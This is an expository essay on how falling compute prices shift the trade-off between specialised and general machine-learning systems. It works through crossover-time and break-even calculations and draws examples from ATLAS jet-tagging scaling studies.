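The bank and the laboratory in that calculation pay the same for a query every year, but in practice the price of computation falls. A fixed budget then buys more compute, which moves both systems further along their scaling curves and can change which one is more accurate. The compute that a specialised system saves also becomes worth less, so the saving may no longer cover the cost of the engineering.

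### How fast prices fall

According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, with a margin of error from 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, and speeds on real workloads can differ substantially.

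The price of an answer of a given quality has fallen much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

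Better chips explain only part of the fall in price. If they account for a factor of 1.49 a year, other causes account for the remaining factor of 8.7. Developers find ways to get the same score from smaller models, and competition reduces what they can charge. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium for it only briefly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to economic forces, hardware and algorithms.

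The fast rate applies to a company that buys answers from language models and can switch to a cheaper model whenever one is good enough. A laboratory that runs one fixed network on its own chips gets only the hardware rate, and only when it replaces the chips. Even companies that get the fast rate may not spend less. *The Price of Progress* also reports that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, presumably because developers spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

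### When a general method overtakes a specialised one

If a specialised design raises the floor on error, the general method overtakes it at some crossover compute C\*. Suppose a project can afford C₀ today and its compute grows g-fold a year. The crossover then arrives after

t = ln(C\* / C₀) / ln g

years. The face detector that assumed upright faces lost its lead at 25 units of compute. If its developers can afford 4 units today and their budget stays fixed, 49% annual growth brings the crossover in about 4.6 years. The largest developers also increase their budgets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the crossover comes after about 16 months.

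The crossover date depends on the logarithm of C\*, so even a rough estimate of C\* can be useful. If the crossover needs ten times as much compute as expected, it comes 5.8 years later at the hardware rate and 1.6 years later at 4.1-fold annual growth. For the colliding objects, the fitted curves put the crossover eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. Taken literally, that is 46 years away at the hardware rate and 13 years away at 4.1-fold growth.

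Estimating the floor is harder. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study from high-energy physics (HEP), includes a test in which small networks learned to imitate a fixed network whose outputs contained random noise. The researchers had chosen the amount of noise, so they knew that no network could get below an error of 0.01. As compute grew, the error fell along a smooth power law from which the floor could not be estimated, and the curve began to flatten only very close to the floor. A fit to that last stretch put the floor at 0.0101, while a single formula fitted to all the runs put it at 0.011. Developers of a specialised system may therefore get little warning that their design has begun to limit it.

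When a specialised design makes the curve steeper, for example with an exponent of 0.3 against the general system's 0.2, the compute multiplier grows as the square root of the specialised system's compute. The multiplier rises 22% a year if that compute grows at the hardware rate, and about doubles each year if it grows 4.1-fold. But a growing multiplier benefits only users who want ever lower errors. If a user needs only the accuracy that the specialised system reaches with 100 units of compute and the general one with 1,000, the specialised system will always save 900 units, and the price of those units will keep falling.

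### When the saving no longer pays for the engineering

A constant multiplier leads to a similar result. The specialised system is always more accurate for the same compute, but it saves less money as compute gets cheaper.

Suppose a general system costs $1,000,000 a year to run. A specialised one that does the same job costs $100,000 a year to run, plus $300,000 a year for the engineers who maintain it. The specialised system saves $900,000 a year in running costs, which is three times the cost of the engineering. If demand stays fixed and both running costs fall r-fold a year, the saving after t years is $900,000 / r^t. It equals the engineering cost when r^t = 3, so the advantage ends after

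t = ln 3 / ln r

years. If demand grows d-fold a year, r / d replaces r in the formula. When demand grows at least as fast as the price falls, the advantage never ends.

| Yearly fall in price | Fixed demand | Demand doubles each year | Demand quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold | 9 months | 15 months | 6.8 years |
| 1.49-fold | 2.8 years | never ends | never ends |
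| 1.4-fold | 3.3 years | never ends | never ends |

The last row uses a rate near the low end of Epoch AI's range. Growth can be as fast as in the right-hand column, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Lower prices can increase demand by making new uses affordable.

The size of the business matters less than its growth. A company with ten times the demand saves $9 million a year, or 30 times the engineering cost, but its advantage lasts only about three times as long. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the advantage lasts 16 months instead of 5.

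The table assumes that both systems get cheaper at the same rate. If the general system instead gets cheaper at the 13-fold rate and the specialised one only at the hardware rate, the specialised system loses its advantage at fixed demand about three weeks sooner. The difference is small because most of the specialised system's cost is engineering. Engineering may also get cheaper, since general coding agents can do some of it. If engineering costs fell as fast as the price of compute, the specialised system would keep its advantage.

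If the $300,000 is instead a single payment and the system needs no maintenance, its lifetime savings total $900,000 / ln r. At the hardware rate, that is about $2.3 million, and the system pays for itself in a little over four months. At the 13-fold rate, the total is only $351,000, and breaking even takes nine months. If building the system takes just one month, falling prices reduce that total to $283,000, and the project loses money.

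When a specialised system competes with a language model on price alone, how long it takes to build can matter more than how efficient it is. The same system could be a good investment for a laboratory whose only alternative is running a large network on its own machines.

### Whether better algorithms help small systems

Much of the 13-fold rate comes from better algorithms, which may help large projects more than small ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) assumed that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, because letting the scaling exponents change hardly improved the fit to the data. It estimated that algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

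Gundlach and colleagues could not find gains that large in small models. They removed improvements made since 2017 from a small transformer, one at a time, and most saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, they reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for untested improvements still left the total below 100-fold.

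The exception was the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, while a transformer can refer back to any earlier token. The transformer, which makes the weaker assumption about sequences, had the steeper curve. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a moderate loss and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. When the curves and the other known improvements are extended to 2023 budgets, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale, account for 88% of this gain, measured logarithmically.

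The networks in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, so the 3,360-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. It is also sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done little of this for LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The evidence for small gains at small scale is firmer, because Gundlach and colleagues measured most of those gains directly.

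They estimate that at 10^16 FLOPs, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. A team that trains its own small general network should therefore not expect its costs to fall 13-fold a year. If large developers' models can do the task, the team can benefit from their progress by buying the models' answers or distilling the models.

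*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scale, but suggests this may be because compute was growing and researchers were looking for methods that could use it. If so, there may be efficient methods for small compute budgets that few people have looked for, and some could be specialised.

### Jet tagging

Particle physicists are now working out how much of the knowledge built into their models to keep as compute grows. When protons collide in the Large Hadron Collider, quarks and gluons turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Jet tagging is identifying which kind of particle started a jet. Physicists have traditionally improved their taggers with better architectures and inputs.

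ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, has a current tagger, GN3, with about 12 million weights. ATLAS scaled up the same architecture to 86 million weights and trained it on 7.7 billion simulated jets instead of 350 million. Vigl (2026), in *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics*, puts the larger tagger's training compute at about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, compared with roughly 10^18 for GN3. The larger tagger improved about as much as the scaling law had predicted, with no additional physics knowledge built into its design.

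A better tagger can improve a search as much as years of extra collisions would. In one search for pairs of Higgs bosons, each event produces four jets that started from bottom quarks, and the tagger has to recognise all four. If it recognises a share ε of such jets, the signal is proportional to ε⁴. The main background also contains four such jets, so its random variation is proportional to the square root of ε⁴, or ε². The strength of the evidence, which is signal divided by variation, therefore grows as ε², but only as the square root of the number of collisions. A tagger that recognises 10% more of these jets, with no more false alarms, thus strengthens the evidence as much as 46% more data would (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Vigl equates the gain from larger models with five to eight years of running the experiment.

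But physicists also have to be able to use the larger model. On a chart of training compute, Vigl labelled one model beyond the current one "Deployable" and an even larger one "Soon?". CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* asks whether the predicted gains will survive the careful calibration that a tagger needs before production use. The concern is fair because the scaling laws describe performance on simulated jets.

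*How to scale your HEP ML models* tested which kinds of human knowledge still help as compute grows. One kind was a set of extra training tasks, such as predicting which particle tracks start from the same point. These tasks raised the training time per jet from 73 to 101 microseconds at one model size, but networks trained on them still classified jets better at equal compute across the whole range tested. The comparison is unusually fair because it gave each version its own best model size and amount of data.

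Physicists also choose what the network receives. The ATLAS detector has about 100 million readout channels, and software condenses their signals into tracks and other objects before passing these to the tagger. This step can discard information that no amount of compute will recover later. In the study, each added type of input lowered the loss but left the slope nearly unchanged. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (Vigl, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the exponent for data stayed between 0.21 and 0.26 across four sets of inputs, and that richer inputs lowered the floor in the fits. The later study could not confirm the lower floor for its main tagger, because its networks were still too far from the floor to measure it.

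The case for built-in symmetry is less settled. *How to scale your HEP ML models* cites a comparison in which equivariant transformers beat standard ones on two datasets of high-energy jets but made little or no difference on an ATLAS dataset like the one GN3 uses. The comparison used datasets of fixed size, so it doesn't show whether the symmetry would still be worth its extra compute if the standard network used that compute to train on more jets. Small tests can also mislead, because scaling became regular only after the networks had trained on several hundred million jets.

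### What a lower price leaves unchanged

Vigl divides the cost of a tagger into three terms:

C = 6ND + kD + mN

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training examples, k the cost of producing one example and m the cost of inference per weight. Cheaper compute lowers the first and last terms. It also lowers k when a computer simulates the examples, as it does for jets, but not when each one needs a laboratory experiment or a patient.

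Repeating scarce data is a poor substitute for collecting more. Vigl estimates that spending ten times as much compute on repeated passes helps at most as much as tripling the data. Vigl and colleagues found that networks trained this way eventually stop improving or overfit. Where related data are scarce too, a sound assumption can therefore keep its value however cheap compute becomes.

Limits on response time also remain. Buying more chips lets a company answer more queries at once, but it doesn't speed up calculations that have to happen one after another. The most accurate model in the fraud comparison took about 75 times as long as the 2-millisecond limit allows. If single answers sped up by 49% a year, which is optimistic, that model would meet the limit in about 11 years. A smaller model that was equally accurate could meet it much sooner.

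Particle physics has even tighter limits. Detectors produce far more data than anyone can store, so automatic systems called triggers decide within microseconds which collisions to keep. *This is SParTA* (2026) cites work on a transformer for triggers that run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange for one task, and on equivariant taggers made smaller and quantised to store their numbers with less precision. Because specialised systems like these are also becoming more efficient, a general system has to improve faster than they do to catch up.

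A specialised network may gain less from each new generation of chips than the average price figures suggest, though, because plain transformers currently suit the available chips better. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for the way ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware.

### Adding structure and removing it later

In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised researchers to add the structure that their current compute and data require, and to remove it later because it will hold back further improvement. He thought researchers enjoy adding structure and pay too little attention to removing it. One of his examples was the original transformer, which used separate weights for its input and output. That made sense for translating between two languages, but it suits conversation less well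 because each answer becomes part of the next input.

Vigl similarly advises physicists to use built-in knowledge that works well at larger scale and to avoid any that complicates scaling up. This is easier to follow than Chung's rule, because some structure never needs removing. AlphaFold 3's developers followed Chung's pattern when they dropped the equivariant module that produced coordinates. The extra training tasks for jets, by contrast, still helped at the largest budgets in the study. Chung's advice works best for assumptions that are only roughly true, because these raise the lowest error a model can reach.

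Hooker doubts that compute will keep bringing the improvements that Chung's advice relies on. In a recent essay on what she calls the slow death of scaling, she argues that the relation between training compute and performance has become uncertain. Many small models now outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, and scaling laws predict a model's training loss better than its ability at particular tasks. She expects more progress from better data, distillation and how people use models after training. If she is right, it could be a long time before more compute makes a specialised system's structure unnecessary.

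The jet-tagging results count against a general slowdown, since more compute and data produced the gains that physicists had predicted. General models' progress in mathematics up to late 2026 also makes a slowdown seem unlikely, although developers don't publish enough to separate the effects of scale and better training. Gundlach and colleagues' results complicate Hooker's argument about small models. Many of the methods that make today's small models good may have come from developers who could afford to experiment at large scale, and distillation requires a large model for the small one to learn from.

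Hooker's examples are also mostly general models. When a small general model matches an older large one, that level of performance becomes cheaper, and a competing specialised system has less time to earn back its engineering costs.
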